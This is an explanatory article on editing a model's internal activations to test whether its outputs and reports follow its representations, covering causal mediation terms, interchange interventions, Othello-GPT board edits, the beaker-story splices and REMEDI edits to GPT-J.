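# Editing a model's internal representation of its input to test whether its reports follow

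## What is edited, and what a change to the input leaves open

Representation editing is an experimental method for finding out what an AI model's answers depend on. A researcher gives the model a picture or a text, changes some of the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and checks whether the answer changes too. The picture or text itself stays unchanged. The method comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained models. It works especially well for *reports*, answers in which a model states a property of its input, such as "the cube is red."

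A model can arrive at a correct report in different ways. It may have encoded the cube's color and used that encoding, or used another copy of the same information stored elsewhere. It may also have guessed, if most cubes in its training pictures were red. All three give the same answer when the cube in the picture is red, so a correct report does not show which one the model used.

### From pixels to the answer

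A vision-language model accepts pictures and text together. For example, a user might show it a picture of a red cube next to a green ball and ask, "What color is the cube?" Usually, a vision encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A projection step then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called *visual tokens*, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the question's tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

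The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. The vector at one layer and one position is an *activation*. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) distinguishes activations, which are temporary and belong to one computation, from weights, the lasting numbers that hold what the model learned in training. A representation edit changes the activations, not the weights. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and "red" gets the highest probability.

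So information about the color has to get from the patches that show the cube to the final position of the question. The pattern of activity that encodes it along the way is a *representation* of the cube's color. To find one, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes an activation **h** and predicts the feature. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies **h** by a learned matrix and adds a constant. If the probe predicts the right color on pictures it wasn't trained on, then **h** contains information about the color.

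A probe can recover information from a model's activations that the model itself doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a language model that processes the moves of a board game. A probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the position on the board using rules it learned in its own training, even if the model never represents the board. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could recover the logical relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location the researchers examined. But when they replaced the activations at those locations, only a few affected the answer in the way the relation should.

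Researchers can edit a model's internal representation in several ways. In Goldstein and Levinstein's deliberately oversimplified example, one coordinate of a vector is 1 for a black square, 0 for a blank one and −1 for a white one, and the researcher changes the value by hand. Real features are seldom confined to one coordinate, so a more common tool is a *steering vector*. To make one, the researcher subtracts the average activation for red cubes from the average for blue cubes, then adds the difference to the activation being edited. An *interchange intervention* copies the activation from a run on a picture of a blue cube into the run on a picture of a red one. Many papers call this activation patching.

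### Two models that recoloring leaves indistinguishable

An alternative is to repaint the cube and leave the model's internal representation unedited. This is an *input perturbation*, and changing only the intended feature is harder than it sounds. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, outlined the relevant region of a photograph with a segmentation tool and repainted it with an image editor, for example from red to green. They then inspected the results by eye and discarded about 10%, because the edit had failed or had altered something outside the region.

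But if the repainting is perfect, the vision encoder receives blue pixels, and everything the model computes from those pixels changes too. Every internal route from the cube to the answer then carries the new color at once.

A toy model makes the trouble concrete. Let the score for "blue" over "red" be

y = a·m + b·d

where m is the object's color code, the representation under study, and d is a second route: another copy of the color, or a cue that goes along with it. Each is −1 for red and +1 for blue. The model answers "blue" when y is positive. Model A relies mostly on m (a = 2, b = 1), and model B mostly on d (a = 1, b = 2).

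| | m | d | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, no edit | −1 | −1 | −3, "red" | −3, "red" |
| Cube recolored blue | +1 | +1 | +3, "blue" | +3, "blue" |
| Red cube, m edited to blue | +1 | −1 | +1, "blue" | −1, "red" |

Recoloring the picture gives the same numbers for both models. Testing more pictures won't distinguish them, because both models compute y = 3m whenever m and d agree. Editing m alone does distinguish them, because A then outputs "blue" while B still outputs "red."

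Changing the picture can sometimes separate m from d. If d is a printed label on the cube that says "red," a researcher can repaint the cube and leave the label, which changes m without changing d. If d is a second copy that the model computes from the same pixels, no picture can change one without the other, so the researcher has to intervene inside the model.

Second copies of this sort do occur. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied how five such models keep track of which object is where, and found two sources of this information. The vision encoder supplies most of it, spread over visual tokens well into the background. The language model adds its own version on the objects' tokens, which plays a secondary role. An experimenter who edited only the object's tokens in the language model's middle layers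 would therefore be editing the secondary source.

Model B's answer did not change, but its score moved from −3 to −1, so m does affect B. An experiment that records only the word "red" would not distinguish B from a model that ignores m completely.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians have a vocabulary for this. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, gave its central terms definitions that also work for nonlinear systems. His running example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. How much of the recovery comes through the aspirin? In the cube example the picture takes the place of the drug, m the place of the aspirin (the *mediator*), and the score y the place of recovery. Write Y(picture, m) for the score with a given picture and a given value of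 m, and let m_red and m_blue be the values that m takes on its own with each picture. Then:

- The **total effect** is Y(blue, m_blue) − Y(red, m_red). Recolor the cube and let everything follow.
- The **direct effect** is Y(blue, m_red) − Y(red, m_red). Recolor the cube, but hold m at the value it had for the red one.
- The **indirect effect** is Y(red, m_blue) − Y(red, m_red). Keep the red cube, and give m the value it would have had for a blue one.

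Pearl calls the direct and indirect effects "natural" because m takes a value it would have had under one condition or the other. For a set of pictures, each effect is averaged over the set. Models A and B both have a total effect of 6. In A, 4 of that is indirect and 2 is direct; in B, 2 is indirect and 4 is direct. An input perturbation measures only the total effect, so it gives the same result for both models. Editing m measures the indirect effect, which differs between them.

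These quantities are hard to measure in patients, because nobody can treat a person, record how much aspirin they take, and then observe the same person untreated but taking that dose. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out that language models avoid this problem, since a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention. They studied gender bias. In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that," a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse," the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, which is about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron (one coordinate of an activation), they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set that neuron to the value it takes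 for "man."

The effects of separate parts add up to the total in models A and B because those models are linear, but in real models they may not. Vig and colleagues edited the neurons of the smallest standard GPT-2 model one at a time, on a set of sentences about professions, and the indirect effects summed to 4.0. Editing all of the neurons at once gave an indirect effect of 112.3. Some of the difference arises because the measure is a ratio, so many small changes to the odds multiply, but Vig and colleagues also interpret it as neurons reinforcing one another. The effects of attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, came much closer to adding up, with a sum within about 11% of the joint effect on another dataset.

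Two more toy models show that when routes interact, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Model C answers "blue" only if both routes carry blue, so y is the smaller of m and d. Recoloring moves y from −1 to +1, a total effect of 2. Editing m alone doesn't change y, because d still carries red, so the indirect effect is 0. The direct effect is also 0. Model D answers "blue" if either route carries blue, so y is the larger of m and d. Its indirect and direct effects are 2 each, which add up to twice the total effect.

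Pearl proved that, in every case, the total effect of going from red to blue equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the change *back*. In model C, recoloring the blue cube red while holding m at its blue value lowers the score from +1 to −1, a direct effect of −2. The indirect effect of going from red to blue is 0, so the formula gives the correct total, 0 − (−2) = 2. In a linear model, the direct effect of the change back has the same size as that of the original change and the opposite sign, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes that when the equation includes an interaction term, there is more than one way to divide the total between the two effects.

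Model C shows that a null result from an edit can mislead. C's answer depends heavily on the code m, but m can't produce "blue" on its own. The dependence shows up when the edit is run in the other direction, where starting from a blue cube and setting m to red flips the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend treating the two directions as separate experiments. One tests whether an activation is sufficient to cause a behavior, the other whether it is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other. The necessity test fails in model D, because d still produces the answer when m is wiped out. Similarly, researchers have found backup components in real transformers that become active when others are disrupted, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

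### Interchange interventions and how to score them

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a *source* and a *base*. The experimenter runs the model on the source and saves the activation at the chosen place, then runs the model on the base with the saved activation substituted at that place. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y at some location and then adds z. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). If the location holds x + y, substituting the source's activation should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This is a demanding prediction because the correct sums are 6 for the base and 15 for the source.

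The same idea extends to features spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a version that first rotates the activation, so that a swap can replace one direction and leave the other directions unchanged.

The score for such experiments is *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as a simple program, the hypothesis being tested, gives when its matching variables are swapped. Ideally researchers would test every ordered pair of inputs, but in practice they test a sample. A score of 100% over all pairs means that the program describes what the network does both under these swaps and on ordinary inputs.

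Their small example shows why the score is useful and how it can make a hypothesis look better than it is. A network computes "p and q," with 0 for false and 1 for true. It has two hidden values, 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, and it answers "true" if their sum is greater than 1. This is right for all four inputs. (For p = q = 1 the sum is 1.05, and no other input gets above 0.55.) The hypothesis is that the first hidden value stands for p and the second for q. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 0 as the source, swapping in the source's first hidden value should make both p and q true, so the program outputs "true." The network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false." Each hidden value also depends slightly on the other input, and without those small contributions the sum stays below 1. Over both hidden values and all pairs of inputs, 26 of 32 swaps agree with the program,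 an accuracy of 81.25%, even though the network is right on every unedited input.

The 81.25% accuracy is worse than it looks. In 24 of those 32 cases the program's output stays the same after the swap, so a swap with no effect would score 75%. Any accuracy figure for swaps should be compared with this kind of baseline. Of the eight swaps that should change the answer, the network gets four right. Geiger, Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in their earlier paper by computing success rates only over swaps that should change the output, which seems better.

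The swap in this example also put the network into a state it could not otherwise reach, because no real input produces the hidden values 0.45 and 0.5 together. This is one of several reasons researchers have disputed, since 2023, how much a successful edit proves.

Swaps can also show how a report forms across the layers. Cui and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, pictures of three colored squares and asked for the color of the one in a given position. They paired each base prompt with a source prompt that had different colors and asked about a different position. Over 100 pairs, they replaced the base's residual stream at the final token with the source's, one layer at a time. Swaps up to layer 19 left the answer unchanged. From layer 20 to layer 22, the model looked to the position the source had asked about but gave the color of the square there in the base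 picture. From layer 23 on, it gave the source's answer. This suggests that the final token receives the position of the requested square first and its color later. An edit to that token at layer 25 would therefore change the answer every time, but it would show very little about whether reports follow the model's representation of its input, because the activation already holds the answer by then and the edit just replaces one report with another.

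### What the edit leaves open in its turn

An edit begins in the middle. It shows what happens downstream of m, and skips whatever normally connects the picture to m.

A hypothetical model E has the same weights as model A (a = 2, b = 1), but the picture does not affect its m. The word "cube" in the question sets m to −1, because most cubes in training were red. Writing +1 into m raises the score from −3 to +1, as in A. Recoloring the cube blue, without editing m, changes only d. The score rises from −3 to −1, and E still answers "red". The change to the picture therefore distinguishes E from A here, whereas the edit alone would make E look like a model that reports the color it has encoded from the picture.

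How serious this problem is depends on where the new value comes from. A steering vector or a hand-set number can write "blue" into a place that no picture ever sets to "blue". An interchange intervention is safer here because it copies whatever the blue picture actually put there. In model E that would be another −1, so the swap would change nothing. Still, a successful swap shows only that some difference between the two pictures reached that place. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching tracks the differences between two inputs and does not detect what they share. If the blue cube is also darker than the red one, the activation may carry brightness. The swap also doesn't show how the model computed the value, because the pasted activation is the result of all the earlier layers' work on the source picture, and any component in those layers could have been the important one.

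Testing the whole route from picture to report requires both kinds of test, and it is best to look at m as well as the answer during the recoloring. For example, in one version of model D, the picture again never reaches m, d tracks the picture faithfully, and either m or d is enough to produce "blue." Recoloring the picture flips the answer through d, and editing m flips it too, so both tests come out positive even though the picture has no connection to m. A probe on m in the recolored run would reveal this.

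Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They keep only pictures where the model answers correctly on the original and gives an answer on the repainted version that would be wrong for the original. They then paste activations from the original run into the repainted run to see where this restores the original answer. Models A and B would both pass the initial filter, but the patching distinguishes them.

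### The parts of a sound experiment

The *target query* is the question whose answer should follow the edit, such as "What color is the cube?" The *edit-consistent answer* is the one that would be correct if the edited representation were true of the picture. If the edit moves a color code from red to blue, that answer is "blue." The experimenter writes it down before running anything, because showing only that the answer changed is a far weaker result. A model that replies "purple" or "there is no cube" has also changed its answer. The test is stronger when the edit-consistent answer is not the name of the edited feature. If the picture had a blue ball instead of a green one, the same edit should change the answer to "Are the cube and the ball the same color?" from "no" to "yes." An edit that merely makes the word "blue" more likely would not be expected to produce that change.

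A *control query* is a question, asked under the same edit, about something the edit should leave alone. "What shape is it?" is an easy one. "What color is the ball?" is harder and more informative, because a steering vector for blue can easily make the model treat everything in the picture as blue. If the ball's reported color changes along with the cube's, the edit has changed the model's answers about color in general, and the result provides little evidence about any representation of this particular cube.

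The last part is a *random edit of equal size*, which adds a vector of the same length as the real edit, in a random direction, at the same layer and position. Any large enough edit can disturb a model, and when only two answers are plausible, a disturbed model will give the expected one fairly often. In a vector with thousands of entries, a random direction has almost no overlap with the color direction, so any effect on the answer comes from the disturbance. This control is rather lenient, because activations normally vary far more along some directions than others, and a model may barely respond to an edit along a direction it never uses. A stricter control is to edit a real but irrelevant feature, such as the size of the cube, by the same amount and check that the answer to the color question does not change.

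## Editing the state of a story or a board game, from 2021

A story can change the state of an object without describing the object again. Suppose a text lists the contents of several beakers and then includes an instruction to drain the second one. The second beaker is now empty, although the earlier description of its contents is still in the text. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) asked whether language models represent such changes and whether the text they generate next depends on those representations.

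The researchers studied two language models, BART and T5. Each has an encoder, which turns a text into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes a continuation from those vectors. The researchers trained both models to write the next instruction in texts from Alchemy, a dataset in which each example lists beakers and the colored liquid in each, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix.

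A linear probe on the vectors for a beaker's entry in the opening list recovered the beaker's final contents about 75% of the time in both models, but guessing that the contents never changed is already right 62.7% of the time. The difference is clearer for whole texts, where the probe got every beaker right in 7.6% of texts with BART and 14.3% with T5, compared with 0% for the no-change guess.

### Splicing two stories

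Li, Nye and Andreas made the edit with an interchange intervention. They encoded two texts that open with the same list of beakers, after which one describes draining the first beaker and the other describes draining the second. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced only the vectors for the second beaker's entry in the list, using the matching vectors from the second text. The entry has the same words in both texts, so its vectors can differ only in what the encoder added from the later sentence.

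No text produced the spliced set of vectors. If the entries encode what the beakers hold, the set describes both beakers as empty, and the decoder should avoid instructions that use either one. The researchers ran this test on a version of Alchemy with machine-generated text, so that a program could check each continuation. The table gives the percentage of continuations that fit, for BART and then T5.

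| Vectors given to the decoder | Fits both texts | Fits the first text (first beaker empty) | Fits the second text (second beaker empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 20.4 / 37.9 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 |
| Second text | 16.1 / 29.1 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| Spliced | 57.7 / 75.4 | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

In T5, the splice made the decoder treat the second beaker as empty almost as reliably as the full second text did. In BART, the effect was about two-thirds as large as the full text's. For the first beaker, which serves as a control, the fit dropped by 6 to 10 points. The splice therefore did some damage, but not nearly enough to explain the change in how the decoder treated the second beaker.

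An experimenter could also empty both beakers by adding a sentence to the text, but the decoder might then avoid the second beaker just because the text mentions draining it. The spliced run avoids this problem because it lacks those words and changes only the entry in the opening list. The edit doesn't show exactly what the entry encodes. An entry encoding "empty" would have the same effect as one encoding "someone just drained this", because the last instruction always drains the whole beaker. Li, Nye and Andreas also left open whether a model's mistakes come from mistakes in its representation of the state.

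### Othello-GPT, step by step

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied the same question in Othello, a two-player board game with exact rules. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color, so a disc's color depends on the moves played since it was placed.

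Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four center squares are full from the start). It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play, written as lists of squares. Its training data included no description of the board, colors or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

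The editing experiment went as follows.

1. The researchers trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to read the whole board from the activation at the latest move. At its best layer it misread 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misread about 26% when they trained it on an untrained transformer.
2. They picked a square, for example E6, and a new color for it, and worked out which moves would be legal on the changed board.
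3. They adjusted the activation **x** in small steps until the probe read E6 as black instead of white. Each step was **x**′ = **x** − α ∂L/∂**x**, where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the changed board and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe uses the same kind of step, but changes the probe's weights and leaves the activations alone.
4. They let the model compute the next layer, edited the result in the same way, and continued up to the last layer. Starting at layer 4 worked best.
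5. If the changed board allowed N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it missed.

The edit reduced the average error against the changed board from 2.68 to 0.12. Both lists contain N moves, so each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal move included and once as a legal move missed. An error of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

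Turning E6 black changes which other squares are legal, so a random disturbance would be unlikely to make the model predict the correct new list. The predicted moves followed the new board, which would not have happened if the gradient steps had changed the probe's output without changing the board state used by the rest of the network. Whether probe-guided edits can still create artifacts is part of a later dispute.

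Li, Hopkins and colleagues also repeated the edit on one square after another and recorded how much each edit changed the probability of a given move. In almost all cases, editing the squares that made the move legal had the largest effect. The exception was moves that captured discs along two lines, where editing one line didn't remove the prediction because the other line was enough to make the move legal, as in model D above.

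### Boards that no game can reach

The 0.12 figure comes from 1,000 cases in which the changed board could occur in a real game. Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. On these the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

An experimenter couldn't run this test by changing the input, because the input is a list of moves and every legal list leads to a reachable board. The experimenter could enter an illegal move, but the rules of Othello don't define the resulting board, so there would be no correct answer to compare with.

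The result counts against one form of the memorization hypothesis, in which the edit works by pushing the activation toward that of a training game with the desired position. This might happen on ordinary boards, but no training game contains an unreachable board. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) tested a related idea directly by overwriting the model's activations with the average from the ten nearest training states. In Othello, this never produced a successful edit.

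It is less clear how unfamiliar these boards are to the model. Whether a move is legal depends on at most eight lines of squares running out from it, and each of those lines can look like one from an ordinary game even when the board as a whole is unreachable. Success on unreachable boards shows that the model can combine familiar parts in a new way, which is a much weaker result than showing it can handle any board.

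*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found another case where an edit worked and a change to the input could not. One of its models received each maze as a sequence of connections. Because of how it encoded positions in the sequence, it failed whenever there were more connections than it had seen in training. When the researchers instead added a connection by editing the activations, the sequence stayed the same length, and the model solved the changed maze at least some of the time. The edit showed that much of the trouble lay in reading the longer sequence, whereas a test on longer inputs alone would have suggested that the model could not handle the extra connections.

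### From gradient steps to vector addition

Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer of Othello-GPT, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler explanation. The probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours," relative to the player whose turn it is.

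It makes sense for Othello-GPT to represent discs as "mine" or "yours" because it predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for each. This also explains why linear probes for black and white failed. A direction that stands for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction stands for black. A nonlinear probe can recover the color by combining "mine" with whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the "mine" and "yours" labels instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

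*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how accurate a probe could be without information about flipped discs. The linear black/white probe scored below that baseline, so information about where players had placed their discs would be enough to explain its accuracy. The linear mine/theirs probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The new coding also made the edit much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues took the probe's "mine" direction for that square, scaled it by a fixed factor, and added it to the residual stream. They did this once at each layer, with no gradient steps. They could also "erase" a disc by adding the "empty" direction, even though the move that placed it was still in the input.

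| Edit | Error without the edit | Error with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, reachable boards (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient steps, unreachable boards (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, changing a disc's color (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erasing a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Subtracting the "just flipped" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

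The last row concerns a feature that nobody looked for at first, the model's encoding of which discs the latest move flipped. Removing that signal for one disc moved the predictions most of the way toward those for a board where the disc had not been flipped, though less completely than the other edits.

Adding a vector is easier to interpret than taking gradient steps. Repeated steps through a nonlinear probe can change an activation in ways that are hard to describe. A single addition tests whether a specific direction encodes the disc, and the low errors are evidence that it does.

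### Why the edits cover several layers, and where they fail

An edit at a single layer tends not to last. In one example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited layer 5 to flip the disc on C4, but by layer 6 the probe again read the original color. Later layers take in information from earlier positions in the move list, which the edit didn't change. When the researchers repeated the edit at several layers, the model stopped restoring the original color.

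Nanda and colleagues also found that the edit worked only if they applied it to enough layers. They suggested that the model may still use information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, or that other parts of the network may compensate for the edit, as backup components do.

The layer where editing starts also matters. Early layers don't yet represent the board reliably, so editing them can do harm. If editing starts only in the deepest layers, the probe's reading changes, but the model has too little computation left to work out the new legal moves.

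Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured this by editing one layer at a time. They took a game position and two alternative next moves, A and B, then edited the activation after B to represent the board after A. If the model used this board representation, its scores for the following move should then resemble those it gives after A. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probe was near its best there, so a researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have edited the wrong one.

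They also trained smaller models. A model with one layer and one attention head still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer models, but editing that board didn't change the models' predictions as expected. A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-size one. The one-layer result may have the same cause as the failure in the last layers, since almost no computation follows the only place to edit. Either way, the probe can read a board that the model doesn't use.

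Late in the game, from about move 30 onward, Nanda and colleagues often found correct move predictions at an earlier layer than a correct representation of the board. The model may use a shortcut when few squares are empty and a growing share of them are legal. Yet editing the board representation at every layer reduced the error in late positions from 1.988 to 0.112. Hazineh and colleagues got weak results late in the game, but they edited only one layer and used a different measure. These results are compatible if the model has both a shortcut and a board representation, and edits to the board sustained across layers can override the shortcut.

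Othello-GPT's own play also gets worse as the game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% at move 58. Their probes could distinguish three kinds of rule violation in the activations, but they left testing whether edits could produce those violations to future work. They also cite a warning from Vafa and colleagues, who studied a version trained on championship games. That model may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes it produce mostly invalid games. A readable board and nearly perfect legal moves on familiar games therefore don't guarantee that a model relies on the board to choose its moves.

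### One probe, two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied what happens when a model has to learn two versions of Othello. They trained transformers the same size as Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of games from two rule sets. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs.

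Chawla and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each rule set and used directions from the standard-game probe to edit boards in games played under the variant. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with the variant's own probe. They interpret this as evidence that the model uses one board representation for both games.

For standard Othello and DelFlank, the two probes' directions overlapped only moderately, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.67 (1 would mean identical directions). The swap still worked, which is good evidence of shared structure but also shows that an edit can succeed with a direction that is somewhat off. The researchers added a strong push at all eight layers, which they note may be more than necessary. Success under those conditions doesn't establish that a probe has found the exact direction the model uses.

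With mixed training, the same list of moves can be legal under two rule sets and lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 that help determine which rules the model applies. They steered these components on move lists that were legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip, then looked at the probability the model gave to next moves that only one of the games allowed. Standard Othello's share of that probability was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered toward the standard rules, and 0.01 when they steered toward NoMidFlip. Steering a different attention head in layer 5 didn't change the share.

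In a related test, adding a "which game" direction at layer 5 led the model to predict more moves that fit NoMidFlip but barely changed how well a probe could read the NoMidFlip board. An edit to the model's representation of the rules can therefore change its moves while its representation of the board stays almost the same. Someone who looked only at the moves could easily mistake a change in one representation for a change in the other.

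A final variant, Iago, keeps the standard rules but scrambles which word stands for which square. The two games' probe directions looked unrelated until the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, which raised their similarity to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same fitting. The researchers then gave the model a standard game and rotated its activations at one layer. At layers 1 to 7, this made the model predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. At layer 8, the edit worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on, again because no computation remained to propagate it.

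Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single architecture, so it is hard to know how far these results extend.

### Moves and instructions as evidence

These experiments give strong evidence that models use the states they represent, because the outputs follow the consequences of each edit. For example, flipping a disc in the represented game makes a distant square a legal move, and emptying a beaker in the represented story rules out an instruction to pour from it.

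However, none of the outputs is a report. Othello-GPT's 60 words all name squares, so it cannot answer "What color is E6?" The claim that it represents E6 as black comes from a probe researchers trained. BART and T5 can produce sentences such as "the second beaker is empty," but in this experiment they wrote instructions, and the scores measured only whether those instructions made sense.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). Roughly, a network has one if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover a simplified state of the world from its activations. The network uses that model if its output can be computed from the recovered state. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose movements depend on its position in an internal floor plan. By this definition, the vacuum can use the plan without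 having words for the rooms.

To report a state, a model also needs a route from its representation of that state to words that describe it. A model could have a route from the state to its actions but lack this one, or it could have both and use a different copy of the information for each. Later experiments tested use and reporting separately. To test whether a report follows an edit, researchers need a model that can answer questions about what they edited.

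## Editing what a text says about an entity, from 2023

GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, often fails to use information about a person from the text it is given. In one example, the text mentions Anita's law office, but the model then describes her as a nurse. The text contains the relevant information, so the problem must lie in how the model processes it.

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, tried writing the information directly into the model's representation of Anita. Their method, REMEDI (representation mediation), turns a statement such as "is a lawyer" into a vector and adds it to the activation for her name. Unlike the experiments with beakers and Othello boards, this one tests a report, because GPT-J can then complete "Anita has the occupation of."

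### Turning a statement into a vector

The edit has four steps.

1. GPT-J processes the statement, and the researchers average its activations over the statement's words. Call the result **h**_attr.
2. They multiply **h**_attr by a learned matrix W and add a learned constant b.
3. They add the result to the activation at the last token of the person's name, at one layer, which gives **z** = **h**_entity + W**h**_attr + b.
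4. GPT-J computes the remaining layers from **z** and continues the text.

W and b are the same for every person and every statement. Hernandez and colleagues trained them by their effect on GPT-J's output. They chose this over adding the directions used by a probe trained to detect whether a name's activation encodes an attribute, because a probe can pick up information the model ignores. In their example, the text is "John went to work at," the statement is "plays the oboe" and the target is "the concert hall." Training adjusts W and b so that the target becomes more likely after the edit to "John."

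The training objective has two other terms. One lowers the probability of the model's original answer, which helps when the model already associates a famous entity with something else. The other penalizes changes to the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer. Without this penalty, the vector could make "concert hall" likely everywhere.

### How often the answer follows

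For the main test, the researchers took one sentence from each of several thousand online biographies, kept only the person's first name, and had GPT-J rank 28 occupations. With the sentence in the prompt, GPT-J ranked the correct occupation first 55% of the time. When REMEDI also turned the sentence into a vector and added it to the name, accuracy rose to 71%. With no biography in the prompt, accuracy was 5% before the edit and 66% after.

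In the test without a biography, the prompt contains only a name, so nearly all of the 66% must come from the edit. In the test with a biography, the edit corrected some of GPT-J's mistakes by putting the information in the name's activation, so the model's own processing of the sentence had probably failed to put it there in a usable form.

However, part of the gain may come from W being better than GPT-J at inferring occupations from sentences, since W was trained on 5,000 biographies labelled with the right occupation. The edit would then add an occupation that GPT-J hadn't inferred anywhere in its activations.

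Hernandez and colleagues also tested edits that contradict what the model learned in training, such as changing the soccer player Megan Rapinoe's sport to tennis. GPT-J gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one 80.2% of the time when the prompt stated the new fact, and 98.2% of the time with the edit. The edit never changed the model's predictions about other entities, but this is a modest result because the edit touches only one name in one run. ROME, which edits the model's weights, affects every later run and changed facts about related entities about 21% of the time.

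The edits affected other facts about the same entity. When the researchers changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. The edit didn't specify his birthplace, so if "Where was Euler born?" were a control query, the changed answer would count as a failure. But Italy is a reasonable guess for an opera composer's birthplace, and a model that uses the edited fact might well make such inferences. Before running an edit, an experimenter needs to decide which other facts should change along with the edited one.

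### Predicting when the model will ignore the text

REMEDI's vectors can also work as a probe. If adding the vector for a fact makes GPT-J act on that fact, an entity's activation may already point in the same direction when the model has encoded the fact from the text. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with prompts such as one that places London Bridge in Arizona and ends with an unfinished sentence about where to go to cross it. They took the dot product of the activation for "London Bridge" with the vector for "is located in Arizona" and with the vector for "is located in London." If the London vector gave the larger value, they predicted that GPT-J would ignore the text.

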